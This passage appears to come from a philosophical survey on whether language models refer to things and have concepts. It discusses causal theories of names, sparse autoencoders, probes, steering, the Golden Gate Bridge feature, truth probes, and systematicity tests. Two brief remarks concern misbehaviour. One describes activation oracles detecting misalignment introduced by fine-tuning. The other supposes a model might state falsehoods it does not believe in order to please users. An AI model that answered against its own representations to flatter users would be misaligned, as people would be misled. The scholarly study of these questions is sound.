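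Names that many people share are harder for the causal view. Cappelen and Dever propose that a name a system uses refers to the dominant source of the information the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If most mentions of "Muhammad" in the training text were about the boxer Muhammad Ali, the name would seem to refer to him. But the score came from the customer's file, which was in the prompt. If sources in the prompt count as well as those in the training text, the name refers to the customer. In other cases there may be no fact about whom the name refers to. Green accepts this possibility because human speech is sometimes ambiguous too.

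Grindrod draws a middle position from Gareth Evans, who distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal with the thing itself and can add to the shared information about it, while consumers only use that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" and can still use it to refer to him. Grindrod thinks models are consumers of every name they use. This fits a chatbot whose only information about the world comes from text, but an agent that inspects a new machine through a camera and reports a fault seems to be partly a producer.

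### Libraries and invented names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop a version of the causal view in which models have no beliefs or intentions and resemble libraries or photocopiers. If a page of a biography of Shakespeare fell into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy would still refer to him, because it came from words that the biographer used to refer to him. They call this derivative reference.

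Unlike a photocopier, however, a model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that copies single words at random from a large body of text. If it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would have its meaning, but nothing would bind them into a sentence. Another program takes an existing sentence and replaces the name with a random one, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original. Grammatical structure is not always enough to make a sentence meaningful, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. They propose that a model's new sentences are meaningful because the model passes on the intelligibility of its training text. A model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

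Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model would learn the same weights from a language that had the grammar and statistics of English but quite different meanings. They conclude that models respond to statistics, not intelligibility. An externalist can accept that the weights would be the same. The liquid on Hilary Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth passes for water but is not H₂O, much as the distant planet matches Venus but is not Venus. The word "water" on Twin Earth stands for that liquid. Two identical networks with different histories could likewise refer to different things.

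Names that a model makes up are a greater problem, because they have no history of use. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name, and give facts about the person under that name without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that.

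Perhaps a person's intention links a model's words to things outside the text. The maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, even one nobody has ever thought of, and a model's developers might have a similar general intention about its words. Or the user who wrote the prompt might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the story. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the prompt. They find it more promising to appeal to the reader's understanding, but a reader understands words that the wind draws in sand equally well, which makes it hard to explain why those words have no meaning.

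A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Keeling and Street rely on a form of interpretationism under which the success of such explanations is enough for having a mind. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat invented names as some evidence that models have intentions. Pepp suggests that, to refer, a model may need only the more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind.

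The name might instead be short for the description in the story, whose words refer in the ordinary derivative way. But the description fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just nearly as well, since he sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. A tester could ask many times, from the same point in the conversation, where Starlight was born. If the model always answered Arras, where Robespierre was born, that would suggest the name already referred to him. If it sometimes answered Decize, Saint-Just's birthplace, the name probably had no definite reference when it first appeared. A story about an obscure person would make a better test, because anyone reading this one might guess Robespierre.

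Lederman and Mahowald also expected models to be able to draw new pictures with keyboard characters and name the parts. Coding agents now do something similar in ordinary work when they create a file, name it, and later open it by that name. The name is causally linked to a new thing, and this link does not depend on anyone's earlier use of the name.

### Whether training can point a state at the world

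A model's words can refer to things even if none of its internal states do. Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider the internal states. They hold that a state represents something in the world if it has a suitable causal link to that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying information about that thing. This function makes error possible. A frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has misrepresented the dirt as a fly, because evolution shaped its visual system to catch flies.

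The causal link can run through text, as our own link to Aristotle does. The function is harder to establish for a base model, as the arthritis example showed, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can provide it. Suppose a model writes that Venus has one moon. A rater marks this as false, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers less likely. After many such corrections, the model will have some states because they help it get the facts about Venus right. If one of these states later leads it to write "one moon", the model has misrepresented the planet.

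Raters can only reward answers they believe, though, so the states might have the function of matching raters' opinions instead. This objection is weaker where something other than opinion checks the answer, such as running a program to see whether it works.

Grindrod objects that post-training is too small a change to turn a model that doesn't represent the world into one that does, since most of what makes models impressive comes from pretraining. Lederman and Mahowald similarly note that base models already produce text that seems meaningful. But a state's function depends on what it was selected for, and a short period of selection can change that. A base model's words could also refer to things through chains of earlier use, before any of the model's states had the function of representing the world.

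Coelho Mollo and Millière also claim that sensors are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer to things outside the text. On their account, a text-only model whose factual errors raters have corrected can have states that represent cats. A model trained only to judge which captions belong with which images may lack such states, even if it was trained on photographs of cats, because its task concerns pairs of data items. Their claim that sensors are unnecessary is convincing, given how much people know only from reading.

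The second half is less secure. Captions usually match images because both are about the same thing, so the image model may succeed by tracking cats, and training may have selected some of its states because they track cats. But if so, a base model might also predict text about cats partly by tracking facts about cats, in which case it would not need post-training to represent them. Sensors do make one kind of reference much easier, since a system with a camera can pick out "that beach ball" even when nobody has written about it.

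A printed astronomy book refers to Venus, although the book does not think. If a model's words refer only as the book's do, a reader can rely on them as claims about a planet, but they are no evidence that the model is thinking about Venus. Green distinguishes what words refer to from what a speaker refers to. A neighbour who points at a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful" is referring to the wolfhound, although "deerhound" names another breed. She can do this because she is thinking about the dog in front of her. An internal state with the function of representing Venus would bring a model closer to thinking about Venus than a book could come. But a frog has a state with the function of representing flies, and it probably cannot think that flies are smaller than frogs, or that there were no flies yesterday.

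## Concepts as internal states of the network

If a language model has concepts in the representational sense, it should have internal states that stand for many things and be able to do far more with them than a frog can do with its state for flies. Researchers can look for such states directly, since they can read every number in a network and change any of them while the network runs, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

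### Features as directions

Most of this research assumes that a network represents a thing or property by a direction in its activations. On this assumption, the vector for a token at any one layer, called an activation vector, is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. In a sentence about Venus, the feature for planets might be strong while the feature for cricket has zero strength.

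A network seems to have far more features than its vectors have numbers. Directions at exact right angles would need one dimension each, but many more will fit if they can overlap slightly, and the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. A toy example with three features in two dimensions shows how it works:

- planet: (1, 0)
- salt: (−0.5, 0.87)
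- cricket: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can read a feature's strength by multiplying the matching numbers of the activation vector and the feature's direction, adding the results, and treating anything below zero as zero. Text about a planet might produce the vector (2, 0). This gives 2 for planet and −1 for each of the other features, which counts as zero, so only the planet feature registers. But text about salt on a planet, with both features at strength 2, produces (1, 1.74), and each of the two reads as only about 1 instead of 2. This error matters little if salt and planets seldom come up together.

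Because features overlap, no single number in the vector stands for planets. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the features again. It computes a strength for each candidate feature,

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

and uses the weighted sum above to rebuild the activation vector. Calling the rebuilt vector x̂ and giving every direction a length of 1, training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small on average:

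|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They name each one afterwards by reading the passages in which it was strongest.

With a probe, researchers choose the property in advance. They label many texts as having it or lacking it, and train a simple classifier on the resulting activation vectors. A linear probe computes a score,

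score = w · x + b

and a positive score means that the property is present. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. To find out, researchers change the activations and watch what the model writes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction:

x′ = x + αd

Adding three times the cricket direction to the planet vector (2, 0) gives (0.5, −2.61). The new vector has a cricket reading of about 2 and a planet reading of 0.5. If the labels are right, the model should start writing about cricket.

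### When a state represents something

Engineers often call any activation pattern that correlates with the input a representation, but philosophers usually require more. According to Millière and Buckner, theories have converged on two conditions: the state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. The state must also be able to be wrong. Otherwise, when a frog snaps at a speck of dirt, its internal state would count as correctly detecting "flies or specks".

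Millière and Buckner illustrate these tests with a simple case, whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To test whether the model has this information, researchers train a probe on sentences labeled by whether the subject is singular or plural, then try it on new sentences. To test whether the model uses the information, they erase it, changing the rest of the activation vector as little as possible, and check whether the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. When Karim Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, agreement got worse. Swapping the information is a stronger test than erasing it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) give the example of "I ate these", after which "apples" is much more likely than "apple". If researchers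 change the plural state to a singular one, "apple" should become the more likely word.

Researchers can test for misrepresentation when the model makes a mistake, such as writing "The key to the cabinets are". The model may have represented the subject as plural, or it may have represented it correctly and gone wrong later. If a probe classifies the state as plural, and shifting the state towards singular makes the model write "is", then a mistaken state probably caused the wrong verb. Calling the state mistaken assumes that training gave it the function of tracking the subject's number, which helps the model predict verbs. This function concerns only language, but Coelho Mollo and Millière try to extend it to the world with their argument about post-training.

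Kenneth Li and colleagues applied the tests to something other than grammar, using a small model called Othello-GPT. They trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. Discs often change colour during a game, so the move that filled a square doesn't show who holds it now. The best probes still identified the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful probe might learn the rules and compute the board from a record of the moves. But when Li's team altered the activations as if a disc had changed colour, the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board.

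### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature in a full-sized model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had room for about 34 million features. About 65% of these were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token.

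One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to English descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and Anthropic reported that it also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. To test whether the feature was specific to the bridge, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 cases in which the feature was active. Claude 3 Opus rated the bridge as present whenever the feature was strongly active. When the feature was weakly active, the text was often about other bridges or monuments.

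*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active, so the name fits only the strongest activations. The criticism of the label is fair. The weak activations may be interference from overlapping directions, as in the toy example, or the feature may stand for something vaguer than one bridge.

The researchers also fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude had previously said it had no physical form, but when asked now, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but a setting so far outside the normal range doesn't show what the feature usually does. A gentler test would be to turn the feature off and ask what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called. If the feature normally links the description to the name, the model should do worse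 on that question but no worse on one about the Brooklyn Bridge.

Other features cover even more varied inputs. One in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for eyes that responds to words in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to lines of code that draw eyes. Goldstein and Levinstein report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same core features are active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the network put the result into the right language. Such features are hard to explain as links between particular words, since a smiley and a line of drawing code share no words with a sentence about eyes.

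### Telling the improbable from the impossible

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models represent how plausible an event is. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical. The main set of sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman. They estimated that sentences of all four kinds were about equally common in ordinary text, so a model could not sort them simply by how often it had seen them.

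For each pair of categories, the researchers ran matched sentences through a model and recorded the activation vector at the final full stop. They subtracted one vector from the other and averaged the differences:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ might come from a sentence about an improbable event and r₋ from one about an impossible event. To classify a new pair of sentences, they multiplied each sentence's activation vector by v and labeled the one with the higher result improbable.

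They then tested the vectors on different kinds of sentences. Some described biologically impossible events, such as a person being born with two wings. Some were nonsense that used the same words as a sensible sentence, as in "The laptop bought the teacher." In other pairs, the words in the nonsense were more closely related than those in the sensible sentence. For example, microscopes have more to do with scientific research than travellers do, but only a traveller can fund it. In models with at least two billion weights, the vectors did as well as the probabilities the models gave the sentences, and sometimes far better. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* gives an accuracy of roughly 85% for telling improbable events from impossible ones, which are among the hardest to separate.

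Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict people's answers. They fitted a simple statistical model to the answers for all but one scenario, then predicted the answers for the remaining one. The table gives some results for Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google.

| "Someone is about to…" | People who called it possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
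| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from the vectors follow people's judgements fairly closely, even where people disagree, while those from sentence probability barely change from one row to the next. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about plausibility. The evidence that the models use this information is weaker, since the researchers describe their steering results as preliminary. It is also unclear what the vector separating improbable from impossible events represents, because it correlated not only with how likely people found an event but also with how easy the sentence was to imagine and how grammatical it was.

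Goldstein and Levinstein describe a newer method that doesn't use fixed categories, the activation oracle, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues presented in 2026. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Oracles have detected misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced into a model. Goldstein and Levinstein think that both autoencoders and oracles partly answer the worry about probes, because nobody trains them to find one chosen property. This argument is more convincing for autoencoders, because an oracle is a powerful model and could work out things from the activations that the original network never worked out. Researchers would still have to change the activations to check an oracle's answers.

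### Conceptual understanding and cruder mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features like these amount to a form of understanding, because to understand something is to grasp connections. A concept connects the different forms in which one thing can appear, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature does this for the bridge's name, a description of it and a photograph. Features also connect to one another. When the feature for cats is strong, later parts of the network can activate features for mammals and fur, which Beckmann and Queloz compare to knowing that a bachelor is an unmarried man. They call this level conceptual understanding and place two levels above it, connecting features into facts and finding the principle behind many facts.

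Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. This suggests that the edit changed something more general than one memorised sentence. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, cites the experiment as evidence for tacit knowledge, meaning an inner structure that guides behaviour although nobody wrote it in as a rule. Budding contrasts tacit knowledge with merely conforming to a rule. A network that sorts cats from dogs correctly may conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and its answers alone don't show which, if either, it relies on.

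Beckmann and Queloz also find that cruder mechanisms work alongside the sophisticated ones. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude uses at least two pathways. One responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more probable, while the other responds to the name and makes "basketball" more probable and the alternatives less so. Othello-GPT represents the board, but it also has narrow rules that apply only when a certain square has certain neighbours, and it seems to rely less on this representation near the end of a game. Jack Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the second kind, the model largely lost its ability to recite passages and answer questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

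Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and seldom confer. Finding a good feature for planets therefore doesn't show that the feature produced any particular sentence about Venus. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them and look for a simpler principle, and that this is partly why we trust people's understanding. This contrast is somewhat overstated for models that write long reasoning traces, since they sometimes correct a hasty answer along the way. Even for these models, a researcher who wants to explain one answer has to find out which mechanisms produced it.

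### Correlation, structure and truth

A feature may correlate with a thing without being about it. Any system that predicts text well will have internal variables that correlate with whatever gave rise to the text. Beckmann and Queloz reply that steering shows the Golden Gate Bridge feature is more than a passive correlate. Yet a state can have effects and still track the wrong thing. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on all the horse photographs in its training data. Its state for the watermark correlated with horses and caused the answer "horse", but it was not about horses. Showing the classifier a horse without a watermark would expose this. The bridge feature does well on this kind of test because it responds to a photograph, a Greek sentence and an English nickname, which have nothing obvious in common except that they concern the same bridge.

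Another objection, from Klein (2025) in *What Do Language Models Model?*, is that human language depends on "supralinear" formats, roughly those with more structure than items in a row, while transformers support linear formats at best. Klein concludes that language models are models of the text we train them on, not of human abilities. The argument relies on a distinction between representing structure and having a structured representation. The sentence "The ring is in the box in the drawer" and a single agreed code word could both describe the same arrangement, but only the sentence has parts that can be rearranged to say that the box is in the ring. Similarly, a probe may show that a network carries information about a sentence's structure even if the network's states have no such structure.

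If a network added up its features for Venus, the Sun and orbiting, it would get the same vector for "Venus orbits the Sun" and "The Sun orbits Venus". To distinguish them, it would need some way to mark which body orbits the other, and research on variable binding looks for one. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we shouldn't expect a single answer, since one network may contain several formats. If so, finding simple sums in one part of a network doesn't rule out more sentence-like representations elsewhere.

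Probes for truth have had particular trouble. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that earlier researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had learned from. This would happen if a probe had learned to detect sentences that look like ordinary encyclopedia entries. It would classify both "Venus is a planet" and "Venus is not a planet" as true, because the two sentences look much alike. A probe that always gives a statement and its negation the same label is wrong about the negation whenever it is right about the statement.

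Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief. The state should track the truth accurately and be logically coherent, the same method should read it across different subjects, and the model should use it. These probes' failure on negations most plainly violates the coherence condition. It shows that the probes had not found a general representation of truth, but the models may still have one.

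Even a good representation of truth would not settle whether a model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal representations, but belief also requires stable dispositions to act. Someone who believes a bridge is closed and wants to cross the river will normally take another route. A model might represent Venus as having no moons and still write that Venus has one because the user seemed to expect that answer. Its answers may also change when the user rephrases the question. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that a model may have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say things it doesn't believe.

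They leave the question of belief open, though they find the behaviour of coding agents suggestive because these agents write plans, follow them, and change them when a test fails. But a user sets the agents' goals, and each session starts with no memory of the last. The lack of memory matters less when an agent keeps files and reads them later.

### Whether a feature has a sense

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds both to the bridge's name and to "the colored bridge in SF". These differ in sense by Frege's test, since a visitor could know the name and doubt that it belongs to the coloured bridge in front of her. A feature that responds to both in the same way tracks the object regardless of the difference in sense. Beckmann and Queloz call this ability to recognise one thing through its different appearances "same-tracking", a term from Ruth Millikan. Same-tracking is useful, and the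 models that failed to connect David Guetta with Jack Back may have lacked it, but it is closer to reference than to sense.

The difference in sense might come from the other features that are active at the same time. The description of the bridge probably also activates features for colour, and "the evening star" might activate a feature for dusk along with one for Venus. A sense would then correspond to a combination of features, or to that combination's links to the rest of the network. That would fit the idea of conceptual role.

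Othello-GPT shows that a single feature can also present a thing in one way and not another. Li's team had little success with linear probes for black and white discs. Neel Nanda and colleagues instead used linear probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, and recovered the board almost perfectly. The network represents the same black disc as "mine" when Black is about to move and as "yours" one move later, and the difference affects which moves are legal. This is more like a sense than the bridge feature is. However, Othello-GPT only predicts moves, so it cannot accept one thought about the disc and doubt another.

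The story of Ann suggests a test for larger models. Researchers could describe an invented planet under two names without saying that both refer to the same planet, then edit the network's state for one name, for instance to add that the planet has rings. The edit should begin to affect what the model writes about the other name only once the text reveals that the names refer to one planet. Even then, the model should predict that a character who doesn't know this will believe the planet has rings under one name but not the other. A network that did all this would need a state that tracks the planet and other states that keep the two ways of thinking of it separate.

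## Recombining concepts and applying them consistently

Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint is a requirement on thinking, based on the idea that one concept can be part of many thoughts. Someone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G. The grid below applies the constraint to three names and three predicates. Each cell is a thought, marked true or false.

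| | is a planet | has rings | is hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | true | false | true |
| Neptune | true | true | false |
| The Sun | false | false | true |

Suppose Ann can think that Venus is hot and that Neptune has rings. By Evans's constraint, she can also think that Venus has rings, even though this is false and may never have occurred to her. In a table with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, that thought is the cell where the "Venus" row meets the "has rings" column. If she learns the name "Saturn", she adds a row and gains one new thought for each predicate she knows. In general, n names and m predicates give n × m thoughts. Someone who learns 1,000 of each has learned 2,000 items and can think a million thoughts, which a system without this ability would have to learn separately.

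It is less clear whether the constraint applies to combinations such as "Neptune is divisible by three". In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Queloz (2025) notes that some philosophers defend the constraint without restrictions and others defend a weaker version. Evans also denied that thoughts with parts require symbols in the head. On his view, someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy exercises the same ability twice. A network could therefore meet the constraint without containing anything like a sentence.

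### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar observation to argue against neural networks. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They called this systematicity. Fodor thought a mind capable of only one of these thoughts was conceivable, but that no such minds exist and a theory of the mind should explain why.

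Symbols offer an explanation. Suppose Ann's mind represents the introduction as I(a, b, c), with separate symbols for the relation and the three people. A system that can build this structure can also build I(b, c, a), because it uses the same parts and the same rule. It can infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire by replacing a with "someone", and the same operation works on any other introduction. In a network, the pattern of activity for the whole sentence need not contain patterns for Ann, Bill and Claire, so nothing guarantees that the network can represent the rearranged sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a symbol system. In the second case, they argued, the symbol system explains thinking and the network is only the machinery it runs on.

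Correct behaviour alone would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes an imaginary language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the sentences would handle the language perfectly, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four and never just three.

Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's conclusion that a system can build its representations from parts without being systematic. For example, a programmer could add a rule that only Ann may introduce people. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but reply that such a rule would be an extra complication that needs a reason, so symbol systems are systematic by default. This weaker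 claim leaves room for a rival explanation. If training on ordinary text reliably produced systematic networks, the demands of the training could explain the pattern.

Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents, accepted that networks had to earn their systematicity and proposed a way to do it. His method gives each role in a relation its own vector and combines it with the vector of whatever fills the role. Take two-number vectors for the things and the roles:

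- Venus: (1, 2)
- the Sun: (3, 1)
- the role of orbiting: (1, 0)
- the role of being orbited: (0, 1)

Adding the vectors for Venus and the Sun gives (4, 3), whichever one orbits the other. Smolensky's method first multiplies each number in a thing's vector by each number in its role's vector, which is called taking the tensor product. Venus as the orbiting body becomes (1, 0, 2, 0), and the Sun as the orbited body becomes (0, 3, 0, 1). Their sum, (1, 3, 2, 1), represents Venus orbiting the Sun. The reverse arrangement gives (3, 1, 1, 2). In both sums, the first and third numbers are the orbiting body's vector. Smolensky built this structure in by hand, but nobody builds it into a language model, so a model would have to learn something equivalent.

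### Tests of recombination

Lake and Baroni (2023) made the best-known attempt to show that a network can learn to be systematic, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They invented a small language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations. If "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "repeat three times", then "dax fep" meant three red circles. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new phrases. Lake and Baroni also trained a transformer with only about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 such languages, each with different rules, so that it would learn to work out a new language from examples in its input.

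People gave the answer that the rules required 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when its answers were sampled from its probabilities, and always when it gave its most probable answer. As expected, it made mistakes similar to people's, because Lake and Baroni had included typical human mistakes in the training data. They said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but warned that the method did not extend to kinds of problem outside its training.

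Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested the most systematic version of the network on 100 new phrases in the same language. It always got 51 of them right and 25 wrong, however the words were matched to colours. One phrase it often got wrong differed by a single colour word from one that Lake and Baroni had reported as a success. Its accuracy on this phrase depended on which colour it had to use in a new way, ranging from 62% for green to 16% for yellow. The network could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training, but not once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included shorter and longer repetitions. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, likewise conclude that such networks succeed only on a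 very narrow definition of the task.

These failures show that the network had not acquired a general ability to recombine what it had learned. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current general-purpose networks neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. That conclusion is too broad to draw from a tiny network with a vocabulary of eight words and six colours. They also cite GPT-4's 58% on the original task, but GPT-4 is a model from 2023. They did not test people on their new phrases, though people who could repeat something three or five times could almost certainly repeat it four times.

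Networks find it easier to use a known word in a new place than to handle a new kind of sentence. Millière and Buckner call these lexical and structural generalization. Suppose a network has seen phrases like "in the west" describe only the object of a sentence, as in "Ann photographed the planet in the west". Lexical generalization would be understanding "Ann photographed the comet in the west" after meeting "comet" only in other positions. Structural generalization would be understanding "The planet in the west vanished", where the phrase describes the subject. In artificial tests, standard transformers were nearly perfect at the lexical kind and failed almost completely at the structural kind. Similarly, Lake and Baroni's method brought errors below 1% on tests of new words and word combinations, but every answer was wrong on tests with longer outputs or new sentence structures.

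Some of the structural failures may be due to the tests. Millière and Buckner cite work which found that the formulas in one benchmark linked grammatical structures to their position in the sentence, and that networks learned this accidental link. Performance improved considerably when researchers removed the link without changing what the sentences meant. In any case, Evans's constraint concerns the cells of a grid, so lexical generalization tests it more directly. Structural generalization bears on productivity, the ability to keep producing new and more complex thoughts.

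### Variable binding

Behavioural tests cannot show whether a network's representations have parts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting claims in this debate to confusing how a network behaves with how its representations are structured. Researchers can look for the parts by studying variable binding, the way a system keeps track of which value goes with which name.

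Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on short programs. A program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j" and end with a query for the value of w. To find the answer, 2, the network has to follow the chain back from w to j to k. Each program had 17 lines, with chains of up to four steps and other assignments that didn't affect the answer.

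The network learned in three stages. It first guessed digits, with about 12% accuracy. It then learned the shortcut of answering with a number from the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains tended to start there. Finally it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

To find out how the network did this, Wu and colleagues ran it on a second program that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. They copied activations from the second run into the first, one place at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to the new number. This let them follow the value along the chain from layer to layer. They also found separate parts of the activations for letters and for numbers. Swapping only the part for numbers had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the part for letters had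 it 87% of the time. However, the network still used its old shortcut when the answer was in the first line.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can give a network representations with parts it can recombine, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar combinations. There are only 260 ways to pair 26 letters with 10 digits, and the 450,000 training programs must have included all of them, so only the arrangements of lines were new. Language models trained on ordinary text seem to bind differently. Given "Ann lives in Paris and Ben lives in Rome", a model adds one vector to its states for Ann and Paris and another to its states for Ben and Rome, so the shared vector marks who lives where. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they examined from two families.

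Researchers still disagree about whether such mechanisms amount to a classical symbol system. If they do, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the network merely implements their theory. That would disappoint anyone who hoped that networks would replace symbols in psychology, but it would not count against the network's having concepts, because a system that implemented a language of thought would still be thinking in concepts.

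### What systematic thought includes

Queloz argues that the long debate over recombination has hidden a more demanding ideal. He distinguishes four things that people may mean by the systematicity of thought:

- a pattern in what thinkers are able to think, such as that anyone who can think that Venus orbits the Sun can also think that the Sun orbits Venus;
- the structure inside a single thought, whose parts can recur in other thoughts;
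- the degree to which many thoughts fit together, by being consistent, supporting one another, leaving few gaps and following from a small number of principles;
- the ideal of making one's thinking fit together in this way.

Fodor inferred the structure from the pattern, and an inner language from the structure. Queloz replies that the pattern could arise from the way people acquire and practise conceptual abilities. He also thinks recombination is no longer much of an obstacle for networks, partly because of Lake and Baroni's result, which critics dispute. In his view, networks have yet to meet what he calls the hard systematicity challenge, which is to strive towards thoughts that fit together.

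Queloz's main evidence is that a model may sound like a well-informed person in one conversation and flatly contradict itself in the next. Post-training already helps reduce contradictions within a single answer, since raters tend to mark them down. Queloz was writing in 2025, but some of the weaknesses he mentions come from much older models. Contradictions between conversations are also weaker evidence if each conversational thread is a separate thinker, as Chalmers proposes, than if one character speaks in all of them.

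### Applying a concept steadily

Someone who can think that any given thing has rings might still be inconsistent in judging which things do. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this consistency by asking a model to produce something that met a condition, such as an example of a concept, and then asking the same model whether the result met the condition. They ran 3,951 such checks on ten models, covering 491 concepts.

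In one test, models had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer. Some models answered the original question and rewrote it correctly, but then failed to choose "none of the above" in the new version. In another test, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line at a football stadium as an example and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked and strategically important. When asked to check the example, it denied that the line had all of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models averaged 0.89 when they judged a valid example they had given, but only 0.60 when they judged a list of examples.

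This kind of disagreement is not necessarily a fault, since a person who rereads her own list and strikes out a bad example is applying the concept better the second time. Agreement can also be misleading, because a model that accepts every example it is shown will seem consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from a steady grasp of the concept.

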